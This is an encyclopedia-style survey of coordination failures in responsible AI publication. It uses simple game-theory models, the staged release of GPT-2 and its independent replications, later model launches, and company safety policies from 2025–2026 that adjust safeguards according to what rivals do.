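# Coordination failures in responsible AI publication: delays that rivals exploit, conflicting data-release rules and openness conditions on grants

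## Why a decision to publish depends on what others publish

"Publication" in artificial intelligence covers the release of papers, their artifacts and access to models. A project usually yields a paper, which researchers post on a public server as a preprint before peer review and later submit to a conference or journal. The paper's artifacts are the data, the code, the scripts that produced the reported numbers, and often a trained model. A model's weights are a large file of numbers that stores what it has learned. A company can keep that file on its own machines and sell access over the internet, or it can post the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, uses "publication" just as broadly, including blog posts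 and open-source code. It adds that in AI there is often no clear line between spreading research and launching a product.

### Why researchers release, and why they sometimes wait

Openness is the default in the field, and the case for it is strong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people outside a company can audit an open model for bugs and biases and compare the developer's claims with what the model does, and that some research on a model's inner workings needs the weights. Openness also helps defenders, who can run an open model on their own machines to look for security flaws without depending on a handful of suppliers. And it gives access to people whom the big companies serve badly or not at all, including universities without much money, organisations that cannot send sensitive records off their premises, and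 speakers of languages with little training data. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, so part of the team has a commercial stake in openness, but they are still direct about its drawbacks. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, the developer cannot see what they do with it, and a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out.

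Some people delay publication because much AI research is dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. A program that finds security holes, for example, helps attackers as well as defenders. Even an accurate description can be an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Responsible publication means considering such misuse when deciding what to release, when and to whom. Short of total secrecy, researchers can leave out dangerous details, agree on an embargo (a date before which nobody makes the result public), or share sensitive material only with people whose identity and purpose have been verified. They can also release work in steps and check for harm between them, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

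*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) is a small-scale example. The researchers measured how the choice of platform and the volume of posts affect what AI search tools cite, which is useful to anyone who wants to manipulate those tools. They published the measurements but withheld the templates for generating the posts. They published partly because a market for this service already exists, so would-be manipulators could buy the know-how.

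Arguments about what others publish appear almost everywhere in this field. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a broad consensus that open releases should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. This test is sensible, and it makes the danger of publishing something depend on what everyone else has published. Its known weakness is that if each release is only slightly riskier than the last, every laboratory can truthfully say it has added little risk while the total keeps rising, unless somebody has set a limit in advance.

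### Who sets the rules

Laboratories decide first. Some companies review their papers and models for possible harm before release, though they rarely publish details of these reviews. Conferences and journals decide next, and they have power over authors because jobs, tenure and grants depend on formal publication. They can reject a paper, ask for a statement on its possible harms, or accept it only if the data and code are released. Funders can write sharing requirements into a grant before the research begins.

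Partnership on AI addressed its six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It said researchers should report more in their papers (what the work contributes, why they did it, what might follow from it, and how much computing it took) and should discuss consequences routinely. Research leaders should review those consequences early, while a project can still change course, and should commend colleagues who point out harms. Conferences and journals should have referees judge how seriously a paper engages with its consequences, and should set up a separate panel, with wider expertise, for papers that may be too risky to print in full. The panel could ask for redactions, a staged release, or the release of code only to vetted people. The coalition wanted these restrictions kept for rare cases and held that, for most research, the responsible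 course is to publish as widely as possible.

Partnership on AI made no recommendations for funders. It listed grantmakers among the people who shape AI research, but treated funding as largely outside its scope and hoped to reach other groups in later versions. It mentioned that researchers may keep quiet about risks because they fear a paper will sit in review while somebody else publishes first. In a passage on launching products, it also observed that without common norms, one organisation's actions sometimes appear to conflict with another's, and it called for more coordination. But a single person, laboratory or venue can adopt each of its six recommendations alone, and none of them addresses what happens when other laboratories don't adopt them.

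In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe a dinner in March 2019 at which AI researchers played the review board of an imaginary company and decided whether to release an invented breakthrough, for example in video synthesis or the automatic detection of software flaws. Participants noted that not publishing might delay similar work by only a few months or years, since other laboratories could be close behind. Afterwards, 20 of them answered a short survey, which the organisers call unscientific. They were split between keeping openness, adding review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups, but agreed that if the field restricts openness, it should do so by one common standard.

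### The chance that somebody publishes

Three small models show why a common standard would matter. All the numbers in them are illustrative.

Suppose five groups independently reach the same dangerous result. Each wants to do the right thing, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that the result is safe to publish. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With *N* groups and an error rate of *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At the same 10% error rate, it is 65% for ten groups and 88% for twenty.

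Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The group that most underestimates the harm ends up deciding for everyone, even though nobody in the model is greedy or careless. In their version, each agent's estimate equals the true value of acting plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, so that acting is a mistake but not a glaring one, four agents are enough for roughly even odds that at least one acts.

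The 41% figure holds only if the groups err independently. But groups read the same threat assessments and hire from the same places, so their mistakes will partly overlap, and the true figure for five groups is between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups could pool what they know. Each could also lower its own estimate of the benefit of publishing by considering what it would imply if no other group were in favour. Under the paper's assumptions, a lone group should publish if its estimate is positive, while one of four should wait until its estimate is one standard error above zero. The groups could also vote. With five groups and the same 10% error rate, the chance that a majority wrongly favours publication is under 1%.

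Pooling information and voting require AI researchers to tell each other what they have found, and the finding itself may be the hazard. A laboratory can hardly ask its competitors whether they would publish a method without describing it. Biology nonetheless has precedents for coordination. After two papers appeared that some people thought useful to makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen submissions and take outside advice. American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA in 1974, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar settled safety guidelines in February 1975.

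Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives weak support to their principle of deferring to the group, since much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, starts from that concession. In the original paper, Bostrom and colleagues argue that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier ages had a strong bias against acting alone, which science has lost now that it honours whoever is first. The second argument seems right about AI, where being first brings academic credit and often a market as well. But it does not justify letting a majority settle every disputed paper.

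### How much time a delay buys

Most withholding is temporary, so the practical question is how long it works. Say a laboratory plans to hold a result for *T* months. Rivals are working on the same thing, and each is equally likely to get there in any given month, however long it has already tried. If the rivals together arrive at a rate of *r* per month, and whoever arrives first publishes, the chance that the result is still out of circulation after *t* months is e^(−*rt*). Adding that up from zero to *T* gives the average protection:

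(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r* months.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds on the same assumption and states that the rates of independent routes add up. Four rivals who would each take four months on average have a rate of 0.25 per month each and a joint rate of 1 per month.

| Rivals who would publish | Average protection from a planned 6-month delay | From a planned 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
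| none | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| one | 3.1 months | 3.8 months |
| two | 1.9 months | 2.0 months |
| four | 1.0 month | 1.0 month |

With four rivals, doubling the delay adds almost nothing, because the protection can never exceed 1/*r*. Reducing the number of rivals who would publish helps more. The table, read from bottom to top, also shows the value of an agreement to wait. If two of the four rivals promise to wait for the same six months, the protection rises from 1.0 month to 1.9. It rises to 3.1 months if a third agrees and to 6.0 if all four do. More than half of the gain therefore depends on the last rival to agree, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

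A month of protection helps only if somebody uses the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI model that helps both attackers and defenders in the contest over software flaws. Neither releasing it to everyone nor withholding it from everyone gives either side a head start, but defenders gain when they get it first. Commey asks whom a delay holds back. Well-funded attackers may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent, while the volunteers who maintain public software often can do none of these. In Commey's baseline, attackers find a substitute in about 1.05 years on average and defenders in about 1.43. At a one-year horizon, immediate release would therefore add about 39% of the model's usefulness to the attackers' expected capability and 50% to the defenders', because more of the attackers would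 have had it anyway. For casual wrongdoers with no other route, release adds nearly everything. The rates are assumptions, and Commey draws no general verdict from them. Commey's model does show that a claim to have delayed access is incomplete unless it specifies whose access was delayed.

### Two laboratories

So far the rivals have had no choice to make. In the next case, two laboratories each decide whether to wait or publish at once, and each outcome gives both laboratories a score. The first number in each cell is laboratory A's score.

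| | B waits | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A publishes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to publish or wait. If B waits, A gets 4 by publishing and 3 by waiting. If B publishes, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by waiting. A does better by publishing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both publish and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. More trust does not help, because a laboratory that was certain its rival would wait would still do better by publishing. A contest like this, in which one party waits for safety's sake and another gains by releasing in the meantime, is called a delay race.

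Suppose the 4 falls to 2, perhaps because customers, regulators or journals stop rewarding whoever publishes first. If B waits, A gets 3 for waiting and 2 for publishing, so A does better to wait. If B publishes, A still gets 1 for publishing and 0 for waiting, so A does better to publish. Both waiting is now stable, and so is both publishing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Trust does help here, because A should wait if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait.

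In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, analysed the general form of this table. They applied it to investment in safety, including the willingness to delay a release, and named five factors that make cooperation more likely. High trust is a high probability that the other side waits. Shared upside is the 3 each side gets if both wait. Low exposure concerns the 0 for waiting alone, and low advantage concerns the 4 for rushing alone. Shared downside is the 1 each side gets if both rush, and the worse that outcome is, the stronger the reason to avoid it. Changing the 4 turns one game into the other, and the remaining numbers determine how much trust the new game needs. If the 0 in the new game rises to 0.5, for instance because a team gets credit even when its rival went first, A should wait if it thinks B has at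 least a one-in-three chance of waiting.

Real laboratories deal with each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that the prospect of retaliation lowers the gain from betraying a rival today, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a much richer model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader outruns safety work. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint when it is high, and both at levels in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while. This complicates responsible publication, because a laboratory that withholds a result also hides its progress.

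*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then be ahead, so the contest disappears. In a calibration with three laboratories, research effort falls to less than a fifth of the level that would remain if only the contest ended. This benchmark assumes complete openness. Any laboratory that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again, so this remedy also needs an agreement.

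### Where the models stop

The chance that someone publishes a harmful result depends on how harmful it is. In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, if a result is one standard error worse than harmless, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five agents publishes it. The chance falls to 11% at two standard errors and under 1% at three, because almost nobody misjudges an obvious danger. The unilateralist's curse therefore matters most for results whose harm is real but debatable, which include a good deal of dual-use AI research.

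The table also assumes that both laboratories prefer mutual waiting to mutual publishing. If checking, defence and wider access are worth enough, they may prefer mutual publishing, and then there is no dilemma. Each round of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works this way: two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1. Only the accumulating risk of losing everything turns the whole race into a dilemma. Two players who are always safe total 59, and two who never are total 68 before allowing for that risk, so the race becomes a dilemma when the risk passes about 13%. Much of the disagreement over openness is about which side of such a threshold a given result falls on. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, grant that restriction concentrates power and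 that broad access may speed up countermeasures, but doubt that the balance favours openness for biological risks.

Rivals may not be close. If each of the four rivals had a rate of 0.02 a month instead of 0.25, a six-month delay would protect for 4.8 months on average, and an agreement would add little. Being first is also not always worth much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, in which case the 4 in the table is too high. A laboratory that overestimates its rivals will rush unnecessarily. A laboratory that wants to rush, or to keep a profitable method secret, can also present the choice as a judgement about rivals or safety, and Partnership on AI admitted that outsiders find it hard to tell real caution from the protection of trade secrets.

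### Rivals, venues and funders

The models cover two rivals that want the same credit or customers, where one publishes while the other waits. An agreement to wait together could help, as could anything that reduces the benefit of publishing first.

A team's decision to withhold data can conflict with a venue's rules even when no rival is racing to publish. If a conference requires data and code so that others can check the paper, a team that thinks its data are dangerous must hand them over, get an exception or submit elsewhere. The rule requiring disclosure and the rule against releasing dangerous data are both sound, but they conflict because neither was written with the other in mind. The solution is to allow exceptions and have someone competent judge them. Several venues need to share this arrangement, or authors will choose whichever venue is most lenient.

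Conflicts with funders start earlier. A grant or prize may require open release before anyone knows what the research will find, so the researchers have already signed the agreement by the time they see a danger. This ought to be the easiest of the three conflicts to prevent, because only the funder and the researchers need to agree on a different clause.

Venues and funders also affect the race between rivals. A journal that accepts a paper with its sensitive files withheld makes waiting more attractive to a laboratory. A funder that demands everything within months makes waiting less attractive. It also speeds up the release of results, which affects other laboratories that are trying to hold one back.

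## Models held back before 2024: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first chatbots

The models in this section are weak by current standards. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described how one rented server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch. But the people involved have since explained their decisions at length. The fullest record is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, several of them at OpenAI.

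### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, so GPT-2 can continue any passage a user gives it. OpenAI published a paper and a version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It also acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

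The plan for a staged release, with larger versions to follow the first, came in May.

| 2019 | OpenAI released | Others released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million, with sample outputs from all four sizes | Grover, a similar model for writing fake news: training code and smaller versions |
| August | 774 million | a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, by two students at Brown University |
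| September | | a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce, and the largest Grover |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | |

Meanwhile OpenAI gave the larger versions to four university groups under a legal agreement, and its staff monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that they found people discussing misuse but no working code and no large-scale abuse. Most of these people understood little about machine learning, and there were fewer of them by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement, so the warning had itself attracted some of the interest. They also acknowledged that they could not observe skilled, well-funded groups such as state agencies, and that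 several governments had experimented with language models. Their findings are therefore reassuring only about less capable groups, such as spammers and trolls.

The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell survey, participants rated the credibility of GPT-2's articles at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI applied the marginal-risk test to its own earlier release, taking the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model, since the 774-million version was already public.

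### The people who rebuilt it

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google supplied the computing free through a programme that lends researchers its AI chips, and Leahy later valued it at about $43,000.

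Staff from OpenAI, among them its policy head Jack Clark, talked to Leahy for an hour and told him more about disinformation campaigns than the company had published. He still meant to release his model. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he argued that somebody would eventually build something dangerous and that researchers needed to be in the habit of letting each other wait before then. This persuaded Leahy, who told Shevlane that he did not want to be the famous first case of somebody who refused to cooperate.

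Leahy gave up less than it seemed at the time by withholding his copy, which turned out to be weaker than the smallest GPT-2, a model anyone could already download. A commenter in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion named after Leahy's second essay, called the gesture purely symbolic. Another participant thought he should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. A private message might have worked less well, because Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public.

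Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown, did release their copy, on 22 August. On most tests it was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two reasons for the release in *OpenGPT-2*. They argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could copy the model, so could many others, and the secrecy protected nobody. They also argued that defenders needed large models, which were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. According to Shevlane, the whole project used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted because the first of ten attempts turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. The pair also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI had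 withheld, and Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) describes a new wave of interest in that dataset four years later.

OpenAI held the full model for 264 days. For the last 75 of them, anyone could download the Brown copy.

This was partly a failure of coordination. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions but got no answer, and they never spoke to the policy team. OpenAI also had trouble reaching other groups. It had talked to more than five that had copied GPT-2, and in August it concluded that "Coordination is difficult, but possible". It added that such talks meant being candid about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to contact. Solaiman and colleagues said they had been largely unable to find out how far other replications had got, and asked laboratories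 to set up channels for this. A working channel might have got Gokaslan and Cohen a conversation like Leahy's, but it might not have changed their minds, since they believed that release helped the defence.

Several companies did wait. Hugging Face, then a maker of chatbots, said it would release nothing larger than OpenAI had. The Israeli company AI21 did the same out of respect for colleagues, though it thought the fake-news risk was exaggerated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights, a decision that a senior OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad press. Grover's developers kept their largest model off the internet until September, when they released it on the grounds that other large models were already public. Until then, they sent it to people who asked by email and seemed genuine. Salesforce consulted Partnership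 on AI about its own model but not OpenAI's policy team. Shevlane judges the episode a partial success that delayed a comparable downloadable model by four to seven months.

A promise among laboratories would not have bound two master's students. Google had more control over the outcome, because all the copies, including Grover and the Salesforce model, ran on its cloud service. Gokaslan says Google wanted published work that showed off its chips while it was still much easier to train such models on them than on Nvidia's. After the publicity around Leahy, the Google team asked the Brown students to release quietly. A few months later, in January 2020, Google's own researchers built a chatbot called Meena and withheld it while they weighed the risks, so one division was holding back its own model not long after another had paid for copies of OpenAI's. An agreement covering the few suppliers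 able to give away $50,000 of computing would have done more than one covering authors.

### Whether GPT-2 was overhyped

Many people took the February announcement for a publicity stunt. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called "too dangerous to release" an overwrought headline. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped to build Grover, applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that releasing the model in stages achieved little because it was so easy to copy, but that doing so could set a useful precedent.

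Clark replied that the field would one day need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed. Others released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule until November, saying it wanted to complete one full test of the process. A senior employee told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic, and that publication norms had to start changing while the effort still looked like a joke, or they would not be ready when it mattered. The same employee recalled that a Google blog post in January 2019 had mentioned the prospect of generating long, realistic articles. OpenAI wanted to speak first and frame the debate.

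This answers the accusation of bad faith fairly well, but it weakens the reason OpenAI led with in February, that this particular model was dangerous, because a rehearsal would have been just as useful with a harmless one. Clark (2024) later seemed to half agree in *Import AI 375*, looking back on "very confident claims" by wild-eyed technologists, himself included. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark concluded that a forecaster can be right about a risk and badly wrong about when it will arrive.

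Shevlane has a good explanation of why people so readily believe the charge of hype. A new and powerful ability is usually enough to earn scientific credit, and it is also usually what makes a model risky. A laboratory that calls its model unusually dangerous therefore also implies that it is unusually good, and academics already resented the credit that industry laboratories received. The suspicion remained in July 2026, when Thickstun returned to GPT-2 in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* to argue that telling investors how dangerous a product is also tells them how powerful it is.

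### GPT-3 behind an interface

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, had 175 billion parameters and took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. OpenAI posted the paper in May 2020 and opened a paid service in June. It kept the weights on its own machines, and customers' programs sent text to the model and received text back through an application programming interface (API). This let OpenAI vet developers, monitor their use and cut off those who broke its rules, which it could not do with GPT-2 once someone had downloaded it.

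The same arrangement lets a company charge for access, and accounts from inside OpenAI are mixed about why it was adopted. The senior employee told Shevlane that the interface began in early 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers. Colleagues then noticed that it might be good enough to sell, when the company had some incentive to show Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, that it could earn money. Shevlane leaves open whether protection against misuse was the aim or a side benefit.

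OpenAI's researchers had meanwhile tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. They held the paper back for some months because they worried about speeding up a race towards much more general AI, then wrote it to be long and dull and published no blog post. The employee described the wait as nerve-racking, because a rival could have published first at any moment. The paid service undid much of this effort. Web searches for GPT-3 peaked in July, nearly two months after the paper, when early users began showing that it could write working software.

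Leahy thought OpenAI had made a grave mistake by showing everyone that simply making models bigger worked. In July 2020 he nonetheless co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that grew out of a pandemic hobby project. Its first aim, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, was to replicate GPT-3. In the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, he spoke of getting the technology to people who could do valuable research with it. The group released GPT-Neo, an open-weight model, in March 2021. Leahy had withheld his own version of GPT-2 as a student, but he was now helping to release the kind of model OpenAI had kept closed, an example of the conflicting actions that Partnership on AI described that year.

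GPT-Neo did little to weaken OpenAI's position, however, because its largest version had 2.7 billion parameters, about one sixty-fifth of GPT-3's. In February 2022, roughly two years after GPT-3 appeared, Shevlane could still find no open equivalent. An international collaboration of researchers released BLOOM, an open model of the same size, that July. GPT-3 took longer to replicate than GPT-2 mostly because of the cost. At the price the Brown students paid, a run with 100 times the computing would have cost about $5 million, which students were unlikely to get. This expense delayed replication in a way that an agreement among laboratories could not have, but only until computing became cheaper and richer groups took an interest.

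Holding back a model's weights also requires that nobody leaks them. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The chatbots of 2022

By the middle of 2022, at least two companies had a capable chatbot that the public could not freely use. Google showed LaMDA, the successor to Meena, in May 2021 but said it needed more work on safety, bias and accuracy. In August 2022, Google let people on a waiting list try a few narrow demonstrations. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it only for its own safety research. The company later said it had not wanted to speed up the race in AI abilities.

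OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational version of a model in the GPT-3 family, on 30 November 2022, calling it a research preview. It was free to anyone with an account and passed a million users within five days. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and that staff had prepared the release in about two weeks. According to The Atlantic, the rumour inside the company was that the rival was Anthropic.

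If that is right, OpenAI hurried to get ahead of a competitor that had decided to wait. If the two companies were in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, credible news of Anthropic's plans might have persuaded OpenAI to wait too. It is doubtful that this would have been enough, because OpenAI also wanted to learn from users, and few people inside the company expected ChatGPT to be such a success.

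Google's response shows how quickly a rival's release can change a company's view of its own risks. CNBC reported that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that the company had much more reputational risk than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. Within weeks the New York Times reported that Google had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business, and then that it planned to recalibrate how much risk it would accept and speed up its reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March, saying that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

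Google publicly gave safety reasons for waiting, and these had a real basis, since LaMDA did invent facts and could produce offensive text. In private, its managers cited the risk to its reputation. Many reporters also inferred a commercial motive, since a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on the adverts beside search results. Anthropic waited because of concerns about the race itself, and lost an early lead in the market by doing so. LaMDA's faults had hardly changed between November and February, so Google's reversal shows that the risk it would accept depended on what competitors were doing.

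### Papers with less in them

The change affected papers too. In March 2023, OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the weightier reason at that point and that safety would become a weightier one later.

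According to the same report, OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how the way it launched GPT-4 might affect the pace of the whole industry. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI launched without the further six months. It had already spent months on testing, but the episode suggests that a company gives little weight to a forecast that its launch will speed up the whole industry when it sets the date.

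The Financial Times reported in April 2025, after interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made authors persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Some staff said the laboratory had become reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. One said the laboratory had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked security research and said it gave affected firms time to fix a flaw before publishing. The company said its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

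By this account, the embargo was mainly commercial. Its criterion was strategic value, and even a harmless paper can have a lot of that. But withholding a method for six months also withholds it from people who would misuse it, and a company could truthfully cite that benefit whenever somebody objected.

### Why outsiders cannot easily tell

Keeping weights private, filtering customers and delaying a paper all make misuse harder and protect revenue, so these decisions alone are weak evidence of a developer's motive. Better evidence is usually internal. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had each quietly declined to release models on grounds of risk, but could not get an interview with any of the researchers behind those projects. Developers also have to keep some of the evidence private, because a detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous can itself be an information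 hazard. Clark gave Leahy a fuller account of the possible misuses in a private call than OpenAI had given in public.

People within a company can also want different things. At OpenAI, the researchers who built GPT-3 hoped it would attract little notice, while the people selling it needed customers. A review process created for one purpose can also serve another. Shevlane thinks internal review before publication probably helps explain why Google and its peers withheld risky models. In 2020, after the same kind of review, Google asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected the company wanted to suppress criticism of a technology it was developing. Gebru left in the dispute that followed.

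One outward sign that helps is whether a developer gave up something valuable by holding a model back. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) that Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude was a credible signal for this reason, and contrasted it with the rush that ChatGPT had set off. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The test is imperfect because a young company may also gain customers and recruits from a reputation for caution. It works badly for GPT-3 because controlled access to the model was the product OpenAI sold.

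Another sign of a delay's purpose is whether the company says beforehand what it is waiting for and lets outsiders examine the model in the meantime. OpenAI did fairly well on this with GPT-2. In February 2019 it promised to discuss its decision publicly in six months, and it did. It listed the factors behind each release, gave the larger versions to outside researchers and published their less comfortable findings. But OpenAI chose the partners, and most academics had to wait for the public releases, which is why the Grover team thought the policy harmful. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering. Such a board could also have told the public whether a delay had a safety purpose without revealing the hazard.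 The companies holding back chatbots a year later did not answer to any such board.

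## Models held back in 2025 and 2026, and what rivals did

By 2025 the largest AI companies had published policies on dangerous models, listing the abilities they would test for and the safeguards they would add before release. Outsiders could now compare a company's conduct with its written promises, which they could not do in 2022, when Google and Anthropic held back their chatbots. Several of these promises depend on what rivals do.

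### Two open-weight models in one week

On 12 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which it had planned to launch the following week. Altman wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, it was the second postponement that summer.

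Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, posted the weights of its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, the day before Sam Altman posted that OpenAI would delay its open model. The delay did not cause Moonshot's release, but the release meant that developers who wanted a strong open model did not have to wait for OpenAI. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, 24 days after Altman's post.

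OpenAI's researchers published a safety test with the model. They had trained it further to make it as good as they could at biological and hacking tasks, as a determined abuser might. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. They concluded that it might slightly raise what open models could do in biology but did not advance the frontier much. K2 had just strengthened this marginal-risk argument by adding to the open models available for comparison.

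The two companies were not in conflict that July, so an agreement would have had nothing to settle between them. But an agreement among developers of open models could have required all of them to run a test like OpenAI's. The test would have to come before any weights were posted, because nobody can act on a bad result afterwards.

### Safety policies with an exit

Three months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most capable models. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

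Other companies had similar provisions. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

The reasoning is fair for any one company. If a rival has already given everyone a dangerous tool, a second company gains little safety by holding back its own version. But when several companies reason this way at once, the least careful of them sets the standard. A company can easily be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. The requirement to announce an adjustment is the most useful part of OpenAI's clause, since it gives governments and other companies a chance to object.

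Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy was first published in September 2023. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promising to act alone made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

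In the new version, Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

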